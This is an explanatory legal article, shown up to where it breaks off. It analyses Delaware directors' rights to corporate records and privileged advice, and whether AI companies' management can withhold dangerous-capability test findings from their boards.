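# Directors' rights to company information under Delaware law, and whether AI companies can withhold dangerous-capability findings from their boards

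## What a Delaware board does, and what a dangerous-capability finding is

Under Delaware law, a corporation's directors have a broad right to its information because they supervise the business for the stockholders who own it, and they cannot supervise what they do not know about. Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, for example, and the results can themselves be dangerous. A company's management (its chief executive and other officers) may therefore conclude that some results should go only to people who need them, and that the directors do not. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on whether management can withhold results from directors on these grounds, so the answer has to come from the statutes and from cases about other kinds of secrets.

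### Directors, officers and stockholders

Stockholders own a corporation's shares, and their main power is to choose the directors, who govern it together as the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, stockholders elect directors by a plurality of votes unless the company has set a different rule. In most cases, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director, with or without cause.

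The central rule is section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the state's main corporate statute. It provides that the business and affairs of every corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*). The directors of a very small company may manage it themselves, while those of a large one appoint executives, decide the biggest questions and supervise the rest. Stockholders do not manage the company in either case. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, calls this a cardinal precept of Delaware law and traces it to the 1984 case *Aronson v. Lewis*.

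Under an exception in Section 141(a), a company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document usually called its charter, can give some or all of the board's powers to someone else. Whether the default applies therefore depends on the charter. At least one AI developer has used its charter to change how its directors must decide about safety.

A board acts by vote. Unless the charter or bylaws (the company's internal rules) set other numbers, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can bind the company. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a decision. A single director has one vote and cannot give the staff orders, so it matters whether a right to information belongs to each director or only to the board as a body. Delaware gives each director an individual right to inspect company records.

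Officers get their titles and duties from the bylaws or a board resolution, and the board chooses them unless the bylaws prescribe another method. A chief executive therefore has no independent claim to run the company. The same statute also protects a director who relies in good faith on what officers and employees report. Directors are thus expected to depend on management for most of what they know. But the protection covers only information that someone has presented.

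Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties that bind a person who has power over someone else's interests. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists two, loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own, and care means, in large part, learning enough before deciding. Officers also owe both duties. Under the business judgment rule, if directors have been loyal and careful, a court will generally leave their business decisions alone even when the decisions turn out badly.

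### Which AI developers are Delaware corporations

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts hold a company's directors to the law of the state where it incorporated, which need not be the state where it has its offices. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, the US Supreme Court said that state law governs a corporation's internal affairs except where federal law expressly gives directors particular responsibilities toward stockholders. Several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors.

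Anthropic, PBC, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company filed the statement in October 2026, ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally has the authority to elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of Anthropic's board.

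OpenAI consists of two main corporations, each with its own board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Both are Delaware corporations, as the Florida Attorney General stated in a June 2026 complaint against them. The Foundation was incorporated in Delaware in 2015, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace any of them at any time. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, it planned for all but one of the Foundation's directors to sit on the Group's board too.

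Directors who sit on both boards owe separate duties to each. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about the restructuring, requires the Foundation to have them take annual training on the difference. The agreement also treats the duties of both boards as a matter of Delaware law, although both corporations have their headquarters in California. The Foundation's nonprofit status does not exempt it from section 141. Delaware nonprofits are ordinarily "nonstock" corporations, which have members or a governing body instead of stockholders, and the Delaware Code applies the section to them unless their charters provide otherwise.

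Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a conventional Delaware corporation, according to the cover of its *Form 10-Q* (2026). So is Meta, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

The main exception among the big American developers is xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 (Berg, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, 2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so Texas law governs its directors' duties. A Delaware ruling might persuade a Texas court but would not bind it.

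### Public benefit corporations

Two of the companies above have PBC in their names, which stands for public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a for-profit corporation whose board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

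Directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). An Alphabet director who wanted to hold back a profitable model because it could help a poisoner would need to tie that choice to the company's long-run value. This is usually easy, since releasing the model could lead to lawsuits, regulation, or lost customers. An Anthropic director could give weight to the potential victims directly.

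OpenAI Group's charter goes further. According to the California Attorney General, it requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon is clearly a safety matter, so directors would not apply the usual three-way balance.

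A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is "informed and disinterested" and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue for a failure to balance, because the balancing requirement does not create a duty to them. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

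The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, applied this protection on July 29, 2026 in *Drakes Landing*. The board of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that arranges loans for international students, had approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have looked for the deal that paid stockholders most. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to maximize stockholder value when control changes hands. MPower had used a committee of disinterested directors, who had independent advisers and compared alternatives.

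That is very different from management withholding information from its board, and the ruling should not be stretched to cover such a case. However, the statute's protection depends on the director being informed, so directors of a public benefit corporation who vote on releasing a model without knowing what its testers found seem to have a weaker claim to that protection than directors who knew. It is harder to say how much weaker, since directors may also rely in good faith on what management tells them.

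The ordinary rules about boards still apply to a public benefit corporation. It is subject to all of Delaware's general corporation law except where the special provisions for public benefit corporations differ, and those provisions leave the board to manage the business.

### What counts as a dangerous-capability finding

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that an AI model can materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Help is material if it adds significantly to the danger, for example by getting a novice past the step where novices usually fail, rather than just repeating what any microbiology textbook contains.

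People tend to talk about such a finding as a single secret that one either shares or keeps. It has at least four layers:

1. The existence of the finding. Somebody at the company has tested a model and found a dangerous ability.
2. Its severity. This includes the kind of harm, its likely scale, how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and whether the company's safeguards stop it.
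3. The evidence. What did the testers do, how often did the model succeed, how sure are they, and what did they leave untested?
4. The harmful details. These are the questions that drew out the dangerous answers, and the answers themselves: a genetic sequence, a laboratory method, working attack code.

These layers are not legal categories, and they overlap. A test transcript can be both the best evidence that the danger is real and a set of instructions. A precise enough account of severity may reveal which pathogen is involved. Separating the layers is still useful because a strong argument for keeping the fourth secret may not justify withholding the first.

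In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a company, a hazard claim is management's argument that it must withhold information because its spread could cause harm.

Bostrom distinguished several kinds of information hazard, three of which bear on the layers. A data hazard lies in specifics, and it matches the fourth layer almost exactly. One of Bostrom's examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because knowing that something is possible can be enough to start a capable person working on it, as with the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent option, even one that is already public, because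 an attacker would otherwise have to search for it among countless others.

Because of these last two categories, the upper layers are not automatically safe. The sentence "Our model can help with this class of pathogen" contains no instructions, but an attacker could still learn from it where to look and which model to steal. Management would be right to keep it out of a press release. But secrecy can also attract attention because, as Bostrom pointed out, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

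Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but expressly left aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Calling something an information hazard therefore identifies a potential harm without showing that the harm is large or that any particular person should be kept ignorant. The catalogue is also broad enough to include the risk that a competitor learns a firm's secrets, and even the risk of embarrassment. An executive could correctly call an embarrassing test result an information hazard even if letting the directors read it would make nobody outside the company less safe.

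### An invented example

Suppose an AI company is a Delaware corporation whose charter leaves the board's ordinary powers in place. The company has a new, unreleased model. Eight employees, including the chief executive, know that the model gives usable help with a pathogen. They have the test results and the model's answers.

The board has seven members. To keep the example simple, the chief executive is not one of them, although the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI sit on their companies' boards. At a regular meeting, the chief executive tells the directors that management is handling "a serious finding" and that saying more would be dangerous.

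The directors now have the first layer and one adjective from the second. They do not know that the finding concerns biology, how good the evidence is, or what the handling consists of. They also do not know which model it involves or whether it bears on that model's release. The board has never voted on who may see findings of this kind, and none of the seven directors has yet asked to see the records.

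## A director's statutory right to inspect company records

If one of the seven directors in the example wanted to see the test results, they could first ask the chief executive. If the chief executive refused, a majority of the board could order management to hand them over. A director who could not win that vote could still use Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which allows "any director" to inspect the company's records.

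### The terms of Section 220(d)

Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine the stock ledger (the register of who owns the shares), the list of stockholders, and the corporation's "books and records, and other corporate records". The last phrase is usually the relevant one for a report on what a model can do.

The director needs "a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". This requirement is easy to meet. Delaware judges have accepted preparing to vote on a budget, checking that board minutes are accurate, and investigating whether other directors have mismanaged the company. In the example, a director might want the results for ordinary board business, such as deciding whether the company should release the model or finding out whether management is handling the danger competently.

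In *Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2019), Chancellor Bouchard explained that directors need to show only that they hold office, that they have demanded inspection, and that the company has refused. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is more likely than not improper. Papa John's, the pizza chain, called no witnesses of its own and failed to prove this.

Judges justify this generous treatment by pointing to directors' fiduciary duties. In *Chammas v. NavLink, Inc.* (2016), Vice Chancellor Noble quoted a 1969 decision that called the right "correlative" with a director's duty to protect the corporation. Noble described the right as "virtually unfettered" and as giving each director access "at least" equal to that of the rest of the board. The words "at least" matter when management has not shared information with any director. Noble ordered NavLink to produce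 contract documents that its officers had exchanged with a customer, so the right can extend to records that no other director has seen.

The Court of Chancery has exclusive jurisdiction to decide whether a director is entitled to an inspection, and it may order one "summarily". In practice, the case is fast and limited to access to records. The court does not decide whether anyone at the company did wrong.

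Under Section 220(d), the court may also set "limitations or conditions" on a director's inspection. When a stockholder asks for records, the statute allows the company itself to impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions and to redact passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose. Section 220(d) does not give the company these powers over a director. A director could argue that because the legislature allowed redaction for stockholder requests, it chose not to allow it here.

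The statute allows a company to refuse a director's request only if the director has an improper purpose. It has no exception for trade secrets, sensitive research or dangerous information. But courts recognize some limits that are not in the statute. For example, a company can sometimes withhold privileged information from a director with whom it is in open conflict, and some communications do not count as company records. The lack of an exception is therefore good evidence against a right to withhold dangerous findings, but a court might still limit access to them.

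### What changed in 2025

Until 2025, stockholders and directors could seek the same company records, although directors had an easier time getting them. As Noble put it, whether a document counted as a company record did not depend on who was asking.

That changed on March 25, 2025, when Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed Senate Bill 21. Stockholders had increasingly been demanding emails and text messages, which companies usually produce only in full litigation. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025) attributes the change to the resulting cost and delay.

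The amended statute defines "books and records" as a list of nine kinds of document:

- the charter
- the bylaws
- minutes of stockholder meetings from the past three years
- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took
- annual financial statements from the past three years
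- certain agreements with stockholders
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

A stockholder can normally get only these records, plus the stock ledger and the list of stockholders. If the company has no minutes or financial statements, the court may order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, a stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, by Holmes, Crough and colleagues, points out that the listed records don't include informal email. It advises companies to resist requests for such email and for officers' documents that never went to the board.

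The definition applies to all of Section 220, so it would have narrowed the directors' right too without the words "and other corporate records". The rules that stop the court from going beyond the list apply only to suits by stockholders. The statute does not define "other corporate records". Older decisions about what counts as a company record are a natural guide, though a director could argue that the new phrase is broader.

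Suppose the testers in the example sent their evaluation report to the chief executive, who never passed it to the board. A stockholder who demanded information about the model's safety would probably get the board minutes. The minutes would show that the directors heard about "a serious finding" and little else. That might help someone sue over poor oversight, but it would not reveal what the model can do.

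The report is not on the list. To get it, the stockholder would have to describe it with "reasonable particularity", perhaps without knowing that it exists, and then meet the compelling-need test. Even if the directors had received the report, it might not be on the list, because the list covers only materials connected with actions the board took. The company could argue that the list excludes a report the directors read but did not act on.

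A director could ask for the evaluation report on that model and explain that the board is responsible for deciding whether to release the model. The report is very likely a corporate record, because employees wrote it to help the company decide what to do with its main product. To refuse the request, the company would have to prove that the director's purpose was improper. Management can therefore keep a report from most stockholders by never showing it to the board, but a director who knows to ask could still obtain it.

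### Which communications count as company records

NavLink ran data centers in the Middle East. Its founders, George Chammas and Laurent Delifer, held two of the six board seats, and two large stockholders, AT&T and Ooredoo, appointed the other four directors. The founders suspected that the other directors were settling business in private before meetings. They also thought management had given them too little information to vote on the budget, so they sued for six categories of records.

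Noble applied three requirements to requests for communications among directors and officers. The director must state a proper purpose. The communications must be company records, meaning that they affect the corporation's "rights, duties, and obligations". And the request must be specific enough for the court to identify the records. The results were mixed:

| Subject | What the court ordered | What the court refused |
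|---|---|---|
| The other directors' general discussions with one another and with management | Nothing | Everything (two categories) |
| Draft board minutes | The board secretary's messages with directors | Messages among the directors alone |
| A customer's request to end two contract addenda | Official documents, acceptances of proposals, and other messages that affected NavLink's legal position | Ordinary conversation with the customer |
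| The budget and three-year plan | Business cases and other supporting documents | Messages about sales, marketing and operations |
| The annual meeting | Management's messages with the company's law firm | Nothing on that subject |

The format of a message did not decide whether it was a record. The secretary's emails counted because keeping the minutes was part of the secretary's job for the corporation. The directors' conversations did not count, even if NavLink had them on its servers, because the founders could not connect them to any official action. Noble was also unwilling to let "mere suspicions" justify a director's search of everything a company holds.

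In an AI company, a message in which the head of testing clears a model for release would probably be a company record, but a chat between two researchers about how much a result worried them probably would not.

This line is hard to draw at a company that does most of its business by chat. Magistrate David (2023), in *Mellado v. ACPDO Parent Inc*, cited later decisions that treat informal messages as company records when a company conducts its business informally. If the only account of a dangerous finding is in a chat thread, management would struggle to argue that the thread is not a record. David did not have to settle the question in that case. The director, Jose Mellado, had asked for practically every message that two other directors had exchanged about the company over nearly two years, and David refused the request as too broad.

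### Emails, lawsuits and confidentiality agreements

John Schnatter founded Papa John's and owned about 30% of its shares. In July 2018, Forbes reported that he had used a racial slur during a training exercise. He resigned as chairman at the board's request, but refused when the board then asked him to resign as a director. The other five directors formed a special committee, which decided within three hours to end two of his agreements with the company. Schnatter suspected that the directors had acted without a proper investigation and demanded 17 categories of documents. The two sides eventually settled their dispute over 13 of the categories.

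The remaining four categories covered messages about Schnatter among the directors, the chief executive and the company's lawyers. Papa John's argued that Schnatter wanted the messages so he could clear his name. Bouchard accepted that he had a personal interest, but found that he also genuinely wanted to investigate how the board had behaved. A director with a personal interest can therefore still have a proper purpose.

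But Bouchard limited Schnatter to messages mentioning him that reflected some consideration of changing his relationship with the company, including assessments of his performance. These could include emails and texts from the directors' and executives' personal accounts and phones. Bouchard reasoned that inspection would be much less useful if people could avoid it by choosing a different way to communicate. He declined to make this a fixed rule, however, and said that courts should weigh the need for the information against the burden of producing it and whether it is available elsewhere.

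By the time of the trial, Schnatter was also suing his fellow directors as a stockholder. Such a suit can defeat a stockholder's request for records, because filing a complaint implies that the stockholder already has enough information to support it. Bouchard held that the suit did not defeat Schnatter's request as a director. A director does not have to show that the records are necessary, and has no power as a director to sue on the company's behalf. Schnatter had also promised not to use the documents in a stockholder suit without the company's consent, and the court made that promise part of its order.

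Papa John's wanted a condition requiring Schnatter to follow the board's confidentiality policy. Bouchard refused to impose one, because a director already has a fiduciary duty to protect the company's information and Schnatter had testified that he would follow the policy. Schnatter's lawyers could see the documents too, subject to the same limit on their use. A director may still have to sign a confidentiality agreement in other cases. Mellado was willing to sign one, and David told the two sides to work out an appropriate order.

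The order also covered privileged messages that the other directors had seen. A later order, in February 2019, protected the special committee's communications with its own lawyers, at least while the committee was still working, according to *Director Not Entitled to Privileged Communications with Board Special Committee* (2019).

### Raw data, access to the model and questions to staff

An evaluation report is an easy case, but a director might also want to read the transcripts behind it, try the model, or talk to the people who tested it. The statute does not mention any of these, so what follows is argument based on its text and the cases above.

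The director's claim is strongest for saved test data, such as logs, scores and transcripts, because the company holds these documents and they are the basis for a decision the board may have to make. In the NavLink case, the founders were entitled to the supporting documents for the budget, including the key assumptions behind the financial projections. Test data supports a safety judgment in much the same way. Management also could not refuse simply because a summary would be enough, since only stockholders have to show that records are necessary.

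The company could reasonably reply that a single transcript out of thousands may not affect the corporation's rights or obligations in the sense that Noble required, and that a demand for all of the data might be too broad. A court could order the company to produce the report, the scores and a sample of transcripts, but how much further the right goes is unsettled.

Access to the model is harder to justify. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in computer files, so a director could argue that they are records. But a director who types questions into the model is using a product and generating new records rather than examining existing ones, and Section 220(d) does not include a right to inspect the company's property. The director could cite the court's power to grant "other and further relief," but that would be a weak basis for extending a right to read documents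 to cover running experiments.

The statute's text does not give directors a right to question staff either. Chammas put detailed questions to NavLink's management at board meetings and got poor answers. The court ordered the company to produce documents but did not order management to give better answers. Chammas and Delifer had abstained from the budget vote because they did not know enough, and a director who cannot get answers about an AI model could abstain from a vote for the same reason. The full board has more power than a single director because it can direct management to arrange a demonstration or send the testers to a meeting.

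A director's right to inspect records may also depend on which company holds them. An express rule sometimes lets stockholders inspect a subsidiary's records, but Section 220(d) refers only to "the corporation's" records. This could affect an Alphabet director who wants results from Google DeepMind, or an OpenAI Foundation director who does not sit on the Group's board. In Mellado's case, David ordered a parent company to produce papers from its subsidiaries' monthly operations meetings, without discussing whether the statute covered them. A parent that already has the records, or can easily get them, would probably find it hard to refuse on this ground.

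### How a suit runs and how long it takes

Before suing for records, a stockholder must send the company a demand under oath and, if it does not reply, wait five business days. Section 220(d), which covers directors, requires neither the oath nor the wait. In practice, directors send the company a letter listing the records they want and why, and sue if it refuses.

The two sides then exchange some evidence before trial (discovery), but much less than in ordinary litigation. In *Chammas v. NavLink, Inc*, an earlier letter ruling from the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2015, Noble warned that extensive discovery can bog down a case that is supposed to be quick. A director also cannot use discovery to get the records the suit is about. Mellado could question one company representative for two hours on three narrow topics.

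Directors have to answer questions as well. Mellado withheld evidence about his contacts with a state agency that was investigating the company. As a penalty, David took away one of a director's main advantages, which is that the company must prove the director's purpose is improper. Mellado instead had to prove that his main purpose was proper, and he did.

The trial usually takes a day. Schnatter made his demand on July 18, 2018, sued eight days later, and went to trial on October 1. The decision came on January 15, 2019, about six months after the demand. Mellado made his demand on July 21, 2023, sued on August 2, and went to trial on November 14. David issued a final report a week later, so this case took only four months from the demand. The company then had three business days to challenge the report, and the two sides still had to agree on an order to carry it out.

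Four to six months is quick for a lawsuit but slow for a decision about releasing an AI model. Management could release the model before the court ruled, leaving the director's question with little practical importance.

A director might therefore ask the court to pause the decision itself. Mellado and his wife, who was also a director, tried this in a separate suit over a planned sale of new shares. They sued on June 14, 2023, and on June 30 the court froze for two weeks the deadline for minority stockholders to take part, so that they could get more information. But the court was worried about the harm to them as investors, because they had to either buy shares without enough information or see their stakes shrink. A director who wanted to delay a model's release would have to show some other harm that could not be repaired later.

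### California's "absolute" right

California's law on directors' inspection is broader than Delaware's. Section 1602 of the California Corporations Code gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy "all books, records and documents of every kind" at any reasonable time. The right also covers the company's physical properties and its subsidiaries, and it has no purpose test. The section applies to companies incorporated in other states if they have their principal office in California or customarily hold board meetings there. On its face, this includes Delaware corporations such as OpenAI's.

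This conflicts with the internal affairs doctrine, under which Delaware law governs. In *Havlicek v. Coast-to-Coast* (1995), a California appeals court nevertheless applied Section 1602 to a Delaware corporation with its main office in California. Two of the company's five directors wanted its records before a merger. Justice Yegan reasoned that Delaware allows companies to restrict directors' access but does not require them to, so the company could give its directors the broader access without breaking Delaware law. The internal affairs doctrine therefore did not prevent the court from applying Section 1602.

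Yegan also assumed that in Delaware the directors would have to prove a proper purpose. Section 220(d) now clearly puts the burden of proof on the company, so the two states' laws are closer than the decision suggests.

The right is not really absolute in California either. Yegan concluded that a court would not have to help a director who openly plans to steal trade secrets and compete with the company, for example. If the company produces evidence that inspection would lead to a legal wrong against it, a court can impose "just and proper conditions" under *Corporations Code § 1603*. Yegan left open whether anything else could justify a restriction. Later California decisions found that directors can lose the right when they are no longer disinterested or when they leave the board, according to *When Is A Director's Inspection Right Not Absolute?* (2010).

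Delaware's courts are unlikely to accept Yegan's view of the internal affairs doctrine. In August 2020, in *JUUL Labs v. Grove*, the Court of Chancery held that a stockholder of a Delaware corporation could not use California's stockholder inspection law, even though the company had its headquarters in California. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the court treated inspection as a "core" matter of internal affairs. It also enforced a clause in JUUL's charter that sent such disputes to Delaware. The reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a director, whose relationship with the corporation is central to its internal affairs.

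A California court might still disagree. WSGR noted in 2020 that the California Supreme Court had not directly addressed the issue. The law firm Allen Matkins' *Beneficial Owner Has No Right To Inspect Delaware Corporation's Books* reports that, in another stockholder case, a California trial court rejected a request for the records of Gilead Sciences, a drug company, because Gilead's charter required such claims to go to Delaware. A director of an AI company who was considering suing in California would therefore need to check the charter for a similar clause, which may lead to months of argument about which court should hear the case. If there is no such clause, *Havlicek* gives the director a serious argument for broader access, including to the company's physical property and its subsidiaries' records.

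## Who may withhold information from a director: the board or management

Delaware courts treat a refusal to give a director information differently depending on who made the decision, and a chief executive who acts alone has the weakest position. At the invented AI company, the chief executive could keep the test results from all seven directors. Alternatively, four directors could read the results and vote to keep them from the other three, or the board could give the matter to a committee of two, which then keeps its work from everyone else.

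The courts have decided who may withhold information from a director mainly in disputes over privileged information, meaning confidential communications with lawyers that a client can normally refuse to disclose. A model's test results are not usually privileged, but these cases are still relevant because privilege is one of the strongest grounds a company has for keeping documents out of a lawsuit, and they show who can use it against a director.

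### A board majority against one director

Morgans Hotel Group, a listed Delaware company, had eight directors. One of them, Jason Kalisman, was a founding member of its largest common stockholder, OTK Associates. In March 2013, OTK announced that it would nominate seven candidates for the board. The other directors then began working on a financial restructuring that would transfer a Miami Beach hotel to firms one of them controlled. When Kalisman asked what was going on, he was told that nothing was under way. On March 29, the company's lawyers emailed him eleven documents totaling 385 pages for a board meeting the next day. Every director except Kalisman voted for the deal.

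In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a director, Kalisman, sued for access to advice from the company's lawyers, and the other directors claimed privilege. Vice Chancellor Laster rejected most of that claim. He held that a director's "essentially unfettered" right to information includes equal access to legal advice, so a company cannot choose which directors receive it.

When a lawyer advises a corporation, Delaware law treats every director as a client, because all the directors are responsible for managing the corporation. Under the joint-client rule in the state's rules of evidence, clients who consult the same lawyer on a shared matter cannot claim privilege against one another if they end up in court. For example, if two business partners hire one lawyer to negotiate a lease and later sue each other over it, neither can withhold the lawyer's letters from the other, though the letters are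 still privileged against the landlord.

Delaware has followed this rule since *Kirby v. Kirby* (1987), according to Laster's opinion in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (2023). *Kirby* was a dispute among four siblings who were directors of a nonstock corporation, so the rule is not limited to companies with stockholders. That matters for a body like the OpenAI Foundation.

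Unlike Delaware's courts, most American courts treat the corporation alone as the client and let its current leaders control the privilege. The Morgans directors cited such cases from outside Delaware to argue that a board majority can claim privilege against a fellow director. Laster replied that those cases do not describe Delaware law. A director of a company incorporated elsewhere, such as SpaceX in Texas, cannot assume that Delaware's rule applies.

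Courts that reject the joint-client rule worry that managers will be less candid with lawyers if a director might later use the advice in a lawsuit. Laster thought this effect was trivial, because companies gain a great deal from legal advice, rarely end up in litigation with their directors, and can plan ahead to exclude a director. That seems broadly right, although we can't tell from the number of reported cases how often the rule has made managers less candid.

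The rule also makes it hard to hide a finding by sending it through the legal department. Privilege protects legal advice, not the underlying facts, although Laster observed that companies often start by claiming it over any message that copies a lawyer. The testers' report would not become legal advice if the chief executive had the general counsel circulate it, and the directors, as joint clients, could normally see any legal advice attached to it.

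Equal access covers ordinary business records too. Matthew Bruckel was a founder and manager of TAUC Holdings, a Delaware limited liability company whose managers had information rights similar to a director's. After the company removed him as chief executive, the other four managers met weekly by Zoom without him. Vice Chancellor Zurn ordered the company to hand over records of those meetings. The managers then stopped meeting as a group of four and took turns joining a "weekly group update", still without Bruckel. They held more than sixty such meetings in about six months.

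In *Matthew M. Bruckel, MD v. TAUC Holdings, LLC* (2023), Vice Chancellor Zurn held that the company had a continuing duty to give every manager the same formal and informal board materials, and warned that Bruckel could seek a contempt finding if it did not. Bruckel also had contractual rights to the company's records, but this duty came from his position as a manager. A company therefore cannot give a director documents once and then go back to withholding board materials.

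A right to equal access would not help the directors at the invented company, because management has given them all the same limited information. They would have to rely on their broader inspection right, or on the rule that management cannot decide by itself what directors may see.

### Three ways to exclude a director from privileged information

Laster listed three limits on a director's access to privileged information:

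1. **A prior agreement.** The parties can agree in advance to reduce the director's access.
2. **An openly formed special committee.** The board can appoint a committee under section 141(c) of the corporate statute, with the excluded director's knowledge. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep its communications with them private, at least to the extent that its ongoing work requires.
3. **Sufficient adversity.** The board or a committee can withhold privileged information once the director and the corporation are in enough conflict that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

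Laster noted that courts had not fully settled the scope of the first two limits. It was unclear how far an agreement can restrict the information that directors need to perform their fiduciary duties, how much a committee must tell the rest of the board while it is working, and how long it can keep its information confidential afterward.

The third limit depends on what the excluded director knew or should have known. At Morgans, the other members of a board committee voted on March 30 to form a subcommittee without Kalisman. From then on he could not expect the company's lawyers to advise him about the deal, so Laster let the company withhold later advice about the deal and the lawsuit. The company wanted an earlier cut-off, arguing that relations had already soured before the vote. Laster refused because the other directors had hidden what they were doing and should not benefit from hiding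 it.

In 2021, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered to buy FairXchange, which ran a futures exchange. Ira Weiss, one of FairXchange's three directors, wanted to hire an investment banker and look at alternatives. The other two wanted to go ahead with the sale, and they began leaving him out. On December 7 he sent a formal demand for information. The next day, holders of most of the company's preferred stock removed him from the board, and the company told him that his demand was "no longer relevant".

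Removal ended Weiss's right to inspect records under Section 220(d), which belongs only to current directors. But two investment funds he managed later sued to have a court value their shares, and asked for the legal advice the company received while he was a director. Laster ordered the company to produce it, apart from communications about Weiss's demand. There had been no agreement and no committee, and nobody had told Weiss that the company considered him an adversary. Laster put the burden of proving adversity on the company.

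Removing a director could therefore be an effective way to stop them from seeing a test report before a model's release, if whoever can remove directors, such as the OpenAI Foundation at OpenAI Group, wants to help management. It would be much less effective at keeping the company's earlier legal advice out of a later lawsuit.

All three limits concern privileged information. Laster did not decide whether a board could use those limits to withhold an ordinary business record, such as an evaluation report, from a director who has a proper purpose for reading it.

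### A committee against directors with a conflict

National Amusements was the controlling stockholder of the broadcaster CBS, with about 80% of the votes but only about 10% of the economic interest. Three of the fourteen CBS directors were affiliated with National Amusements, including Shari Redstone, who controlled it. In 2016 and again in 2018, National Amusements asked CBS to consider combining with Viacom, which National Amusements also controlled. Each time, the CBS board openly set up a special committee of independent directors to evaluate the idea.

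In May 2018, the second committee decided against the merger and proposed a stock dividend that would cut National Amusements' share of the votes to about 20%. The two sides went to court, where National Amusements and its allies argued that the three affiliated directors were joint clients of CBS's lawyers and so had a right to the lawyers' communications with any officer or director, including those on the special committees.

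In *In re CBS Corporation Litigation* (2018), Chancellor Bouchard gave the directors affiliated with National Amusements only part of the information they wanted. He withheld the communications between CBS's lawyers and the committees, along with other legal communications that helped the committees do their work. National Amusements had proposed the merger, which put it on the other side of a negotiation from the committees. The affiliated directors also knew that the board had told CBS's officers, employees and agents to cooperate with the committees, so they could hardly have expected those people to report back to National Amusements.

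For the same period, from September 2016 to mid-May 2018, Bouchard ordered CBS to produce the rest of the legal communications the affiliated directors had requested, because nothing suggested they should have known they were not clients on other subjects. CBS had argued that the directors had been adverse on questions about National Amusements' control since 2005. Bouchard declined to rule on the years before the first committee because the evidence did not yet show when particular conflicts had arisen or what the directors knew about them.

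A director is therefore adverse only on a particular subject and for a particular period, not for all purposes. Suppose one of the seven directors at the AI company also works for a cloud provider that is negotiating to sell it computing power. A committee could keep its legal advice about that contract from the director. *CBS* does not support also withholding legal advice about the dangerous model, unless the director has a conflict there as well.

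It also matters that the CBS board itself formed the committees. Bouchard quoted an earlier decision, *SBC Interactive* (1997), under which a board may deliberate without a conflicted director only if it uses "appropriate governance procedures", such as an open vote to form a special committee. Executives do not meet that standard by quietly leaving a difficult director off an email.

### Management against the board

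The most important case for the invented company began with the rescue of WeWork, a shared-office company that was short of cash in October 2019. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, proposed to take control and provide money. WeWork's board formed a special committee of two directors, Bruce Dunlevie and Lewis Frankfort, to negotiate. The resulting agreement let SoftBank and its Vision Fund choose five of WeWork's ten directors. SoftBank also agreed to offer to buy up to $3 billion of stock from existing stockholders.

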